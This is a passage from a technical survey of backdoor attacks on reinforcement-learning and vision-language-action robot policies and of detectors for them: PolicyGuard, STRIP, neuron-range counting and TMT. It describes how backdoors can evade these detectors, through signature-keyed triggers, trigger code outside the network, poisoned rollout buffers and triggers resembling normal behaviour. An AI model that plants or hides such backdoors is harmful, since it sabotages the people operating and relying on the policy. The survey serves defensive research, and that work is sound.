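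Their plots of drift scores differ between clean and backdoored policies, but in opposite directions in different games. In Breakout, the scores of backdoored policies were more spread out than those of clean ones. In a wrestling game between humanoid robots, the backdoored policies' scores were more concentrated, so a test for unusually high scores could miss the backdoor. Yu and colleagues therefore added a measure for two-player games of how abruptly the estimated density changes from step to step. Without it, the AUC was only 0.80 to 0.84.

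Theory also counts against the idea that a backdoor must cause drift. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, analysed attacks that adjust the poisoned reward to the policy's expected future reward instead of using fixed values such as TrojDRL's +1 and −1. Let M be the clean task, M′ the poisoned one, and V the expected total reward from a state. Their theorem states that, for all clean states s and all policies π,

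V^{M′}_{π\*}(s) ≥ V^{M′}_π(s) if and only if V^M_{π\*}(s) ≥ V^M_π(s)

A policy π\* is optimal in the clean states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the clean task. The poisoned task therefore adds no incentive to act differently when the trigger is absent.

Fixed rewards, by contrast, can give it such a reason. Rathbun and colleagues built a small task with a fast and a slow path to the goal. The fast path is best in the clean task. But each step in a triggered state earns the agent a bonus reward, and the slow path has more of these steps, so the poisoned policy learns to take the slow path. Dormant drift may therefore be a side effect of TrojDRL, the attack in Yu and colleagues' main Atari experiments, rather than a general property of backdoors.

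The theorem doesn't prove that drift is absent in practice. It assumes that triggered states never occur in the clean task and that the attacker knows the policy's expected future reward exactly, while the real attack has to estimate it. It also concerns optimal policies, which actual training rarely produces. Two policies can also earn the same reward with different action probabilities, for example if two actions are equally good.

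*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an even stronger result for image classifiers and similar models. It shows how to add a backdoor that responds only to inputs with a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm that can only query the original and backdoored models will find an input on which they differ, so it can't detect any drift. The proof covers classifiers, but a policy that takes one observation at a time is also a function from inputs to outputs, so the same idea should carry over. A monitor could still notice unusual behaviour once the attacker used the key.

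Backdoors inserted by editing weights are an intermediate case. The attack in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* turns one neuron per layer into a pathway that is inactive without the trigger, so on clean inputs the policy acts like the original with those neurons removed. How much its behaviour changes depends on how important those neurons were. The edited policies kept their full clean score in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, but only 85% of it in Q\*bert and 87% in Seaquest. Some backdoors therefore leave traces in clean behaviour, but the absence of drift doesn't show that a policy is clean.

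### STRIP and blended observations

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), one of the competing methods in the table, tests whether a model's output still depends on its input. It was developed for image classifiers. It blends each incoming image with, say, 100 others and runs the classifier on each blend. The predictions usually vary for a clean image because blending changes its content, but if the image contains a strong trigger, the classifier keeps predicting the attacker's label.

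The method measures this variety by the entropy of the output probabilities,

H = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

averaged over the blended images. For a policy with four actions, equal probabilities give 2 bits, while (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) gives 0.24 bits. The defender measures the entropy of clean inputs, fits a normal distribution and sets the threshold at, for example, its lowest 1%. On handwritten digits with a square trigger, this missed 1.85% of triggered images. On two other image datasets it missed none.

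STRIP needs the output probabilities and a trigger that works on almost any input. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that triggers limited to certain classes could evade it. A backdoor in a policy could similarly respond only in certain game situations. An untargeted trigger, which makes a policy act at random, may not lower the entropy. STRIP also lowers performance in some tasks. Yu and colleagues report that it reduced the clean winning rate from 99% to 87% and from 95% to 79% in two experiments with cooperating agents.

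### Unfamiliar steps in PolicyGuard

PolicyGuard uses states and actions together, so it can flag a common action in a state where the policy wouldn't normally take it. It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance, or degree of uncertainty, with each prediction. The variance is low near the model's training examples and high far from them. Guo and Huang train the model to predict the final reward of a rollout, but use only the variance at test time.

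The training data are 20,000 rollouts of up to 200 steps from a clean environment. At each step, a recurrent network combines the state and action with everything that came before into a list of numbers h. The Gaussian process measures the similarity of two steps with the kernel

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2γ²)

where γ is a length scale, not the discount factor. For a standard Gaussian process with n examples, the variance at a new step is

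Var(h) = k(h, h) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**

**k** lists the similarities between the new step and the examples, K contains those among the examples, and σ² is the noise in the rewards. With one example and no noise, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−d²/γ²), where d is the distance from the example. The variance is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of γ and 0.98 at 2γ. The formula doesn't contain the rewards, so a high variance means the step is unfamiliar, not that it is bad.

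The exact calculation is impractical because the computation required grows with the cube of the number of steps, which can reach 4 million. PolicyGuard therefore summarises the data with at most a few hundred learned reference points, called inducing points. This adds a term to the variance for uncertainty about the values at these points.

The model also includes a summary of the whole rollout, which isn't available while the policy is running. PolicyGuard therefore builds "pseudo trajectories" by appending the remaining steps of a recorded clean rollout to the actual history up to the current step. It repeats this with many recordings, computes the variance at the current step each time, and averages the middle half of the variances. If eight recordings gave 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.30 and 0.90, this average would be 0.05, while the ordinary mean would be 0.18. Accuracy levelled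 off at 64 or more recordings.

### What the theorem assumes

Guo and Huang support the method with two theoretical results. One limits the variance of a step that has many similar steps in the training data. If n of them lie within a distance ρ, the kernel changes at a rate of at most L, and k(h, h) = 1, then

Var(h) ≤ [n(4Lρ − L²ρ²) + σ²]/[n(1 + 2Lρ) + σ²]

With L = 1, ρ = 0.01 and σ² = 0.1, the limit is 0.125 for one neighbour and 0.040 for a hundred neighbours. As more clean data arrive, n grows and ρ can shrink, so the variance of ordinary steps approaches zero.

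The other result is that triggered steps have a higher expected uncertainty score U than benign ones:

E[U(triggered)] > E[U(benign)]

This theorem assumes that the defender trained the model on clean rollouts and that the inducing points represent normal behaviour. It also assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the nearest inducing point than benign steps do, by some margin δ > 0. This last assumption takes for granted what a defender wants to find out, which is whether triggered steps are less familiar than benign ones. It fails if an attacker's triggered behaviour resembles normal play.

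The proof also wrongly assumes that a step farther from every inducing point must have a higher variance, but the variance depends on how the points are arranged too. With γ = 1, no noise, and inducing points at (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), and ignoring the extra term for uncertainty about their values, a benign step at (0.25, 0.5) has a variance of 0.22. A triggered step at (−0.6, 0) is farther from both points but has a variance of only 0.14. This error is harmless if triggered steps are very far from all inducing points, since the variance then approaches its maximum. The case for PolicyGuard therefore depends on its experiments.

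### PolicyGuard's accuracy

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games with TrojDRL patches and four two-player games with BACKDOORL opponents. They used 10,000 steps, half benign and half triggered, and took the triggered steps only from the first four after each trigger. They report that a triggered policy typically takes at least seven bad steps to fail in Atari and ten in the two-player games, so an alarm within the first four could still prevent the failure. BehaviorGuard's default of five abnormal steps would therefore leave little time to prevent a failure in Atari.

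The table shows the mean AUC per step. In the last two columns, the backdoor is in program code outside the network.

| Detector | Observation trigger | Opponent trigger | Observation trigger, outside network | Opponent trigger, outside network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | – | 0.476 | – |
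| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | – | 0.500 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |

SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the output stays the same. PolicyCleanse, by Guo and colleagues, searches for opponent triggers. For the third column, Guo and Huang replaced Neural Cleanse with B3D, a black-box version.

STRIP was better than PolicyGuard at detecting ordinary patches, so a defender who expects a patch and can read the action probabilities might prefer STRIP. PolicyGuard also covers opponent triggers and doesn't need the probabilities. SHINE covers both kinds of trigger but needs the complete episode. PolicyGuard's results in the two-player games ranged from 0.77 in a race between four-legged robots to about 0.90 in a similar race between humanoids.

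An AUC of about 0.86 still means many errors. Against Q-Incept, a newer attack that also uses patches, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with a false positive rate of about 10%. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response. PolicyGuard does not include a fallback action, but Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default.

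Sensor noise can also make normal steps look unfamiliar. When Guo and Huang added random noise to the states, PolicyGuard remained effective up to a magnitude of 0.2 but became much less accurate beyond that. All the experiments were in simulators. A real robot may have worn parts or encounter new lighting or unfamiliar floors, which the variance alone can't distinguish from a trigger.

Guo and Huang describe setting the baseline by fitting the model to the suspect policy's own normal rollouts, but they tested it on policies that had not supplied its training data. Their results suggest that one model can serve several policies. However, they took the test steps from both benign and backdoored policies, so some of the measured difference may be between policies rather than between triggered and untriggered steps. Comparing triggered and untriggered steps of the same backdoored policy would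 separate the two effects.

Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work, while Guo and Huang did test attackers who knew their detector.

### Backdoors outside the network

In the last two columns of the table, the network itself is clean. The attacker adds a second policy, designed to lose, and an if-statement that switches to it when the trigger appears. A user who only sends observations to a remote service or runs a compiled program cannot see this branch.

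STRIP, SCALE-UP, B3D and PolicyCleanse all fell to an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. Guo and Huang's explanation is that there is no learned backdoor for optimisation to find. This explains why the methods that search for a trigger failed. A trained backdoor often responds partly to a nearly correct pattern, so a search can improve its guess step by step. An exact if-statement responds only to the correct pattern, and a 3×3 patch of greyscale pixels has 256⁹ possible patterns, or about 5 × 10²¹.

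STRIP and SCALE-UP don't search for a trigger, so they must fail for another reason. The blending or scaling probably changes the patch enough that the if-statement no longer matches it, and the clean policy responds as usual. If so, both methods might work on backdoor code that accepts approximate matches.

PolicyGuard kept an AUC of 0.868 for observation triggers and 0.878 for opponent triggers because it detects unusual steps regardless of which part of the system chose the action. SHINE's accuracy didn't drop either.

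Methods that inspect the network can fail completely when the attack is in the surrounding code. The network's weights are clean, and if the code bypasses the network, its activations need not contain any sign of the attack. A defender who has the weights but not the code can still replay the logged observations through the network and compare its output with the actions taken. If the network gives an action a probability of 1% each time and the system takes it 20 times in a row, something else is almost certainly choosing the actions.

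Malicious code can also put a backdoor in the network's weights. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes an attack on the rollout buffer, the component that stores recent experience during training. The altered buffer changes observations and rewards so that the policy learns the backdoor, and the finished policy no longer needs the malicious code. Methods that examine weights or activations could therefore still find the backdoor. But retraining with the same buffer would put it back, even in a new network. Attackers have already compromised machine learning software in similar ways, for example by targeting PyTorch users with a malicious package called torchtriton. A defender who plans to retrain a suspect policy should therefore check the training software first.

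## Detecting triggers from unusual neuron activations

BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard evaluate a policy from its behaviour. A defender with white-box access can also monitor the hidden neurons, which may respond to a trigger before the policy does anything unusual.

Vyas and colleagues examined neuron activations after their missing-tile trigger got past the projection filter. They hypothesised that neurons respond differently to a trigger than to the normal goal, which would let a defender detect the trigger however well it blends into the environment. This is plausible because a trigger can change the policy's output only by first changing some activations. The experiment uses a lava environment from *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021), by Ashcraft and Karra, who had expected in-distribution triggers to be especially hard to detect.

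### A cross of lava as the trigger

In each rollout, a line of six lava squares with one gap runs across the grid, which also contains a shorter line of three. Both lines change position between rollouts. The trigger is a cross, which appears when the short line intersects the long one. This rarely happens by chance.

Vyas and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored policy for 60 million steps with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a common actor-critic method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. According to the first author's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), the agent normally earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering lava. When the cross was present, it earned +1 for entering lava and −1 for moving towards the goal. In 1,000 rollouts without the trigger, both policies reached the goal about 95%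 of the time.

The researchers then recorded the activations of the 256 neurons in the backdoored policy's actor network. They collected 3,682 samples with the goal in view and 3,219 with the trigger in view, from 1,000 rollouts each. Steps with both in view counted as trigger steps. Some neurons' activations differed greatly between the two sets. Neuron 26, for example, stayed close to 0 when the goal was in view, but its values spread down to about −40 when the trigger was in view.

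### What the Mann-Whitney tests show

Vyas and colleagues applied a Mann-Whitney U test to each neuron. The test compares every trigger sample with every goal sample and counts the pairs in which the trigger sample has the higher activation, with ties counting as half. Dividing this count U by the number of pairs gives

A = U/(n₁n₂)

If the two distributions are the same, A should be close to 0.5. A is also the AUC of a detector that uses only this neuron, so it measures how useful the neuron is by itself.

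With samples this large, a tiny difference is enough for significance. If the samples are independent, a neuron passes the test at the 5% level when A differs from 0.5 by more than

1.96 · √((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂)) ≈ 0.014

A neuron with an AUC of 0.514 counts as "significant" but is almost useless for detection. In his thesis, Vyas reports that nearly every neuron appeared significant and suggests the sample size as a reason. His heat map marks roughly 240 of the 256 neurons as significant.

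Running 256 tests at the 5% level would produce about 13 false positives by chance, far fewer than 240. A Bonferroni correction would raise the required AUC only from 0.514 to 0.526. The samples are also not independent, because each rollout contributed between three and four on average. Using one value per rollout would raise the required AUC to 0.525 even without the correction. Neurons like number 26 would probably pass any of these tests, so a list of each neuron's AUC would be more useful.

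The test is also a poor way to choose neurons for a detector that flags extreme values. Suppose a neuron's activations are spread evenly between −1 and 1 when the goal is in view, but are −3 half the time and +3 half the time when the trigger is in view. Then A is 0.5 and the test finds no difference, even though every trigger value is outside the normal range. This may matter in practice, because Vyas found that activations were generally more spread out in trigger scenes, and slightly so even for neurons where the test result was not significant.

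### Counting neurons outside their normal range

The detector itself uses no triggered data for calibration. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy for 10,000 rollouts in a clean environment and record the activations of 64 neurons.
2. For each neuron i, find a low quantile lᵢ and a high quantile uᵢ of its clean activations. With the 2% and 98% quantiles, 2% of the clean values lie below the range and 2% above it.
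3. During use, count the activations that fall outside their neuron's range.
4. Flag the rollout as triggered if the count exceeds a threshold.

For a single step with activations hᵢ, the count is

C = Σᵢ 1[hᵢ < lᵢ or hᵢ > uᵢ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with four neurons:

| Neuron | Normal range | Clean step | Triggered step |
|---|---|---|---|
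| A | −1.2 to 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | −0.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 | −22.0 |
| C | −2.0 to 0.1 | −1.1 | 3.5 |
| D | −0.8 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Count | | 1 | 3 |

The count does not measure how far an activation is outside its range. Neuron B adds 1 in both steps, although its value is barely outside the range in the clean step and far outside it in the triggered one. The method takes very little computation, since 64 neurons need 128 comparisons per step.

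Vyas and colleagues built nine detectors by pairing each of three low quantiles (0.5%, 1% and 2%) with each of three high ones (98%, 99% and 99.5%), and tested each detector with thresholds from 1 to 80. The best result, using the 2% and 98% quantiles, was a true positive rate of 92%, a false positive rate of 3% and an F1 of 0.94. This F1 is consistent with a test on equal numbers of clean and triggered rollouts. With 1,000 of each, the detector would raise 920 correct alarms and 30 false ones, a precision of 96.8%.

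They give their best AUC as 0.96 in the introduction and 0.98 in the results. A chart in the thesis shows why the figures differ. The detector with the best F1 had an AUC of 0.96, the lowest of the nine detectors, while two others reached 0.98 (one with the 0.5% and 99% quantiles, the other with the 1% and 99.5% quantiles). All nine AUCs are so close that the choice of quantiles hardly matters in this experiment.

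The threshold matters more, and Vyas and colleagues selected it using the test results. Picking the best of 720 combinations this way inflates the reported accuracy. If the test used 1,000 rollouts of each kind, the inflation is probably small, because sampling error is only about ±1.7 percentage points for the true positive rate and ±1.1 for the false positive rate. The bigger problem is that a real defender has no triggered rollouts to use in making this choice. They acknowledge that the best settings may differ between environments.

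It is also unclear whether the count covers a single step or a whole rollout. Only 64 neurons contribute, so thresholds above 64 make no sense for a single step, but they would make sense for a total over the rollout. Longer rollouts would then have higher counts even without a trigger. According to the thesis, the 10,000 clean rollouts contained about 50,000 steps, or five per rollout. But reaching the opposite corner of this grid takes at least 12 forward moves and one turn, so the researchers may have kept only some of the steps.

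### How correlated neurons change the false alarm rate

With the 2% and 98% quantiles, each neuron is outside its range in 4% of clean steps. The expected count for 64 neurons is therefore 64 × 0.04 = 2.56 per step. If the neurons were independent, the standard deviation would be

√(64 · 0.04 · 0.96) ≈ 1.57

and a clean step would have a count of 8 or more only about 0.4% of the time.

But neurons in one layer share the same inputs, so many of them leave their normal ranges together. This doesn't change the expected count, but it makes high counts more common. If ρ is the average correlation between two neurons being outside their ranges, the standard deviation becomes

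√(64 · 0.04 · 0.96 · (1 + 63ρ))

A correlation of 0.1 between neurons raises the standard deviation of the count from 1.57 to 4.24. With a correlation of 1, the count is 64 in 4% of clean steps and 0 in the rest, so its mean is still 2.56.

Suppose the 64 neurons form eight groups of eight, and the neurons in a group always leave their ranges together, independently of the other groups. A clean step then has a count of at least 8 whenever any group is outside its range, which happens with probability

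1 − 0.96⁸ ≈ 28%

A defender who set the threshold at 8, expecting false alarms in 0.4% of steps, would get them in 28%. Lowering the rate to 0.3% would require a threshold of 24, and a trigger that affects only 15 neurons would then go undetected.

The defender can avoid this mistake by measuring the counts instead of calculating them. They take clean rollouts that they did not use for the quantiles, find the highest count in each, and choose a threshold that, say, 97% of these rollouts stay below. This accounts for correlations between neurons and between steps, and needs no triggered data.

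Correlations also contain information that the count ignores. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are normally distributed, their 2% and 98% quantiles are about ±2.05. The activations 1.5 and −1.5 are each within this range, but the combination is extremely unusual. The Mahalanobis distance measures this:

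D² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations, μ is their clean mean and Σ is their clean covariance matrix. For two neurons, D² averages 2 on clean activations but is 45 for this combination. Vyas and colleagues did not test such a measure, though they suggest more advanced algorithms could improve on their simple detectors.

### Unusual scenes and triggered backdoors

The per-neuron tests compared scenes that differ in more than the trigger. The agent is usually near the end of its route when the goal is in view. When the trigger is in view, the agent may be elsewhere in the grid, has a cross of lava in front of it, and is probably about to do something different. Any of these differences could change the activations. Vyas and colleagues attribute the changes to the influence of the reward function, but the tests can't separate that influence from the effect of seeing more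 lava.

The detector's accuracy doesn't depend on this comparison, because its ranges come from clean rollouts. But a cross of lava is rare in this environment, so a clean policy's neurons might also leave their normal ranges when one appears. The detector would then be detecting unusual scenes rather than an active backdoor. Vyas and colleagues had already trained a clean policy but did not report its activations with the trigger in view.

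Such a detector could still warn of a trigger, but it would also raise alarms for harmless but unfamiliar scenes. The 3% false positive rate doesn't show how often this would happen, because the clean test scenes came from the same random generator as the calibration data. The defender also couldn't conclude from an alarm that the policy is backdoored.

Ashcraft and colleagues used this kind of control when measuring behaviour. They showed clean policies the lava cross in Randomized LavaWorld and scored them on the attacker's task. Clean policies scored 23% to 25%, while backdoored ones scored 93%. The clean policies' score isn't zero, possibly because reaching the goal counted as correct if the policy never saw the cross. Repeating the experiment with activations would take very little extra work.

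A repeat should also use matched scenes. The researcher takes a grid with a cross and moves one of its lava squares to break up the shape. The agent's position, its direction and the number of lava squares in view stay the same. The researcher then feeds both observations to the network and compares the activations for that single step, so that later differences in behaviour can't affect the result. Doing this for a clean and a backdoored policy might give the following average counts (the numbers are invented):

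| Policy | Broken cross | Complete cross | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| Clean | 3 | 15 | 12 |

In this case, most of the increase would come from the unusual shape, and only 5 of the 17 from the backdoor. Each policy's ranges must come from its own clean rollouts, since neuron 26 in one network does not correspond to neuron 26 in the other.

A broken cross might also activate the backdoor, as wall patterns that nearly matched the trigger did in Colorful Memory. The researcher should therefore test patterns that resemble the cross to different degrees and check which ones change the policy's action probabilities.

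Even with these controls, results from one backdoored policy in one environment would be weak evidence about backdoored policies in general. The thesis mentions more than ten positions of the cross, which shows that the detector doesn't depend on one exact location, but the trigger shape and apparently the trained network were the same for all of them. A larger study is feasible, since Ashcraft and colleagues analysed dozens of clean and backdoored policies with a cross trigger.

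### Choosing the layer, the neurons and the time window

The first decision is where in the network to record activations. Vyas shows activations from about −40 to 35, which are presumably the weighted sums that enter each neuron's nonlinear function. They can't be the outputs of ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, or of tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Recording after the nonlinear function can hide the extreme values that the detector looks for. ReLU turns both −5 and −40 into 0, and tanh turns both into almost exactly −1.

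Recording activations after ReLU can also lower the expected count. If a neuron outputs 0 in at least 2% of clean steps, its low quantile is 0 and no activation can fall below it. Only the upper 2% of activations can then fall outside the range, so the expected count for 64 such neurons is at most 1.28 instead of 2.56.

Early layers mostly represent what the agent sees, while later layers are closer to its choice of action. A late layer may show little sign of the trigger if the triggered action is a common one, such as stepping forward. *BLAST* (2025), which describes a backdoor attack on teams of cooperating agents, tested activation clustering on the second-to-last layer and found that it did not separate poisoned samples from clean ones. This result gives some reason not to rely on a late layer alone. Quantile counting might still have worked, because the clustering used only the three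 directions with the most variance, which can miss a large change in a few neurons. A researcher with access to the whole network can record every layer and compare the results at the same false positive rate.

The choice of neurons can bias the result. Vyas refers to "64 selected neurons" out of 256 but doesn't explain how they were selected. If he chose them because they responded strongly to the trigger, the detector used information that a defender wouldn't have. A fair test would use all 256 neurons, or repeat the experiment with many random sets of 64.

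Using more neurons doesn't always help. If a trigger pushes 10 of 64 independent neurons out of their ranges, the number of out-of-range neurons rises by about six standard deviations. With 256 independent neurons, the standard deviation doubles to 3.14, so the same increase is only about three standard deviations. A count could also miss a backdoor that relies on a single neuron per layer, like those in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, so measuring how far the most extreme neuron is from its range would also be useful.

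The ranges also depend on the amount of clean data. If a defender estimates the 2% quantile from 500 independent steps, the true share of activations below it could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 3% because of sampling error. With 50,000 steps, the share would almost certainly be between 1.9% and 2.1%. Successive steps are correlated, so the defender needs more data than these figures suggest.

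The time window determines whether an alarm comes early enough. The published rates are per rollout, so they don't show whether the detector raises its alarm before the agent steps into the lava. The trigger was in view for an average of 3.2 steps per rollout, which leaves little time for a rule that waits for several unusual steps in a row. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a post on the research blog Bentham's Gaze, suggests handing control of a car to a human driver as soon as the detector raises an alarm. The most important figure for that use would be the number of steps between the alarm and the first harmful action, which the study doesn't report.

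Colorful Memory would allow a more informative test of detection timing. One of its triggers is a pattern of three coloured squares beside the starting position, but the agent makes its wrong choice only at the end of the corridor. If the neurons respond when the pattern appears, the defender can intervene at any point before the agent reaches the end. The policy also has to remember the trigger, so the researcher could check whether the unusual activations persist after the pattern is out of view.

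### Replications and related methods

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the detector. The thesis describes the same experiment in more detail, but inconsistently. Its methods chapter describes a network with two layers of 64 neurons, trained for 80 million steps in 32 parallel environments, while the chapter on the experiment describes a convolutional network with 256 actor neurons, trained for 60 million steps in 10 environments. The instructions for the published code, the Alan Turing Institute's *Neural Watchdog*, match the second description, with a model labelled "256_neurons" and 60 million training steps. The code saves the activations at every step and has separate settings for scenes with the goal in view, scenes with the trigger in view, and the detector. Recording a clean policy's response to the trigger should therefore need few changes to the code.

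Other studies offer indirect evidence. Ma and colleagues found no visible difference between the activations of clean and dormant backdoored policies, which is consistent with a signal that appears only when the trigger does. *Angel or Demon* examined 14,664 combinations of backdoor attacks and techniques for keeping a network able to learn. All but one of the techniques weakened the backdoors, which the study attributes to disrupted activation pathways and compressed internal representations. This supports the assumption that backdoors depend on particular patterns of activation. However, the study proposes detecting backdoors by looking for an unusually sharp loss landscape, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the training error. This would screen a policy rather than monitor it while it runs.

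*Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) presents a detector for classifiers that needs no training data. It estimates a backdoor's effect on the activations and identifies the class that the attacker wants the network to output. This method would be difficult to apply to policies whose backdoor has no single target action. In the lava task, for example, the agent may have to turn left, turn right or step forward to reach the lava, depending on where it stands.

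Work on language models suggests a way to get the missing clean comparison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to match the suspect model's activations, then looks for groups of inputs on which the two still differ. The signal grew stronger as the reference model trained longer. When the researchers installed a backdoor gradually, the relevant group of inputs ranked in the top 5% before the backdoor worked reliably.

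For a small policy, a defender could train a second network to reproduce the suspect policy's activations on clean observations. The second network would learn to match each neuron individually, so the defender could compare corresponding neurons at every step. A large difference might still mean only that the scene is unfamiliar, since networks that match on clean data can differ on new inputs. The defender would therefore need to test both networks on rare but harmless scenes before treating a difference as a sign of a trigger.

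## Monitoring the internal representations of large robot policies

The lava detector counted unusual activations among 64 neurons in a policy that performs only one task. Some robots now run on networks with billions of parameters and must perform tasks for which the defender has no clean rollouts. Monitoring these policies is harder because an unfamiliar task can change the activations even when no trigger is present.

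### Vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action policy receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put both the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot arm. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes one example, OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters. The network divides each camera image into 256 patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. The instruction and the robot's joint angles supply more tokens. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. For each time step, the policy outputs three numbers for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts eight time steps in each call to the policy, known as a query, and the robot carries out all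 eight before the policy receives a new image.

These policies mostly learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from rewards. OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, learns to minimise the average difference between its actions and an expert's. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls imitation the dominant way to train such policies, although work on improving them with reinforcement learning is growing rapidly. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes one policy trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The detection experiments on these large policies therefore show whether activation monitoring scales to big networks and new tasks, but not how well it works on policies trained with rewards.

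Which networks a defender has to monitor could depend on how the policy was trained. Xu and colleagues keep the large network fixed and train a small network with reinforcement learning to adjust the large network's actions. A backdoor in the small network wouldn't change how the large one processes an image, so the defender would have to monitor both.

Most of the detection results concern three attacks. *BadVLA* (2025) presents an attack that simply disrupts the task. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduce GoBA, which gives the robot a different goal. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) target a single movement and count the attack as successful only if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger. The table shows the triggers used in the main detection experiments.

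| Attack | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch in the image | The robot fails at its task in no particular way |
| GoBA | A box with a "toxic" label | The robot picks up the box and moves it instead of doing its task |
| DropVLA | Red dot in the image and the word "carefully" in the instruction | The gripper opens |

### How TMT works

*TMT* (2026) presents a detector that combines two models fitted to clean rollouts of the suspect policy. One learns what normal input tokens look like, and the other learns how the tokens normally change from one layer to the next.

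Let X be the input tokens of a query, with N tokens of d numbers each. To train the token model, the researchers mix X with random noise ε:

Z = (1 − t)X + tε

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. A network f receives Z, t and the average token c of the previous query, and learns to predict ε − X. During monitoring, t is set to 0, so Z is just X. The noise averages zero, so the best prediction is −X, and the score measures how far the network is from it:

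s = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖²/(Nd)

Suppose the input is a single token with two numbers, (2, −1), and the network returns (−1.9, 1.1). Their sum is (0.1, 0.1), so the score is (0.1² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.01. If the token is an unfamiliar (2, 3) and the network returns (−1.8, −1), the sum is (0.2, 2) and the score is (0.2² + 2²)/2 = 2.02.

For the transition model, let H_ℓ be the tokens at layer ℓ. The change to the next layer is

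Δ_ℓ = (H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ)/σ_ℓ

where σ_ℓ is the typical size of the change at that layer. A second network predicts Δ_ℓ from H_ℓ, and the score is the average error over the K tokens with the largest errors. This helps with small triggers. If 10 of 256 tokens have an error of 5 and the rest have an error of 1, the average over all tokens is only 1.16, but the average over the ten largest is 5.

Both models detect triggers only because they are imperfect. At t = 0, the token model's correct output is −X for every input, clean or triggered. Each layer of the policy is a fixed function of the layer before, so a perfect transition model would predict triggered changes as accurately as clean ones. The method therefore depends on the two networks having learned these rules only for inputs similar to the clean data.

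The researchers set the thresholds using clean rollouts held out from fitting. For the token model, they take the highest score in each rollout and set the threshold to the 99% quantile of these maxima plus their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. For the transition model, they convert each score into the share of clean rollouts whose maximum is at least that high, and set a minimum for this share. TMT raises an alarm if either model's score crosses its threshold.

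The transition model monitors only one pair of adjacent layers. TMT chooses this pair only after the token model flags a rollout on a familiar task and the transition errors are also abnormal. It selects the pair where the errors exceed the clean level by the most, and keeps monitoring that pair. Nobody has to label the rollout as an attack, but an attack probably has to happen before this part of the detector can start working.

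### Detection on unfamiliar tasks

The main experiments used OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks for a simulated robot arm. The researchers fitted TMT to clean rollouts from three tasks and tested it on the others. For comparison, they also fitted it to those from all ten. The table shows the share of triggered rollouts that each model detected and the share of clean rollouts that the complete detector wrongly flagged.

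| Attack | Tasks | Token model only | Transition model only | TMT | TMT false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Familiar | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| BadVLA | Unseen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | Familiar | 95.4% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | Unseen | 0.57% | 83.43% | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | Familiar | 100% | 72% | 100% | 1.25% |
| DropVLA | Unseen | 15.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 0% |

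On unseen tasks, the token model's detection rate for DropVLA fell from 100% to 15.2%, and for GoBA it fell almost to zero. The model missed triggers but rarely raised false alarms on unfamiliar clean scenes. The transition model did about as well on unseen tasks as on familiar ones. New objects and instructions change the input tokens directly, but the way a layer processes those tokens may change less.

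Nearly all of TMT's success against GoBA and DropVLA on unseen tasks thus comes from the transition model, which requires that earlier incident on a familiar task. If the attacker first uses the trigger on an unfamiliar task, the defender has only the token model. The defender could instead monitor every pair of layers from the beginning, although this would probably cause more false alarms.

With a false positive rate of 8.57% for GoBA, TMT would interrupt about one clean rollout in twelve. The rate could also vary greatly between tasks. If there were 50 clean rollouts for each of seven tasks, 8.57% would be 30 false alarms, and a single difficult task could account for all of them. More rollouts of the same tasks wouldn't show how well TMT works on a new one.

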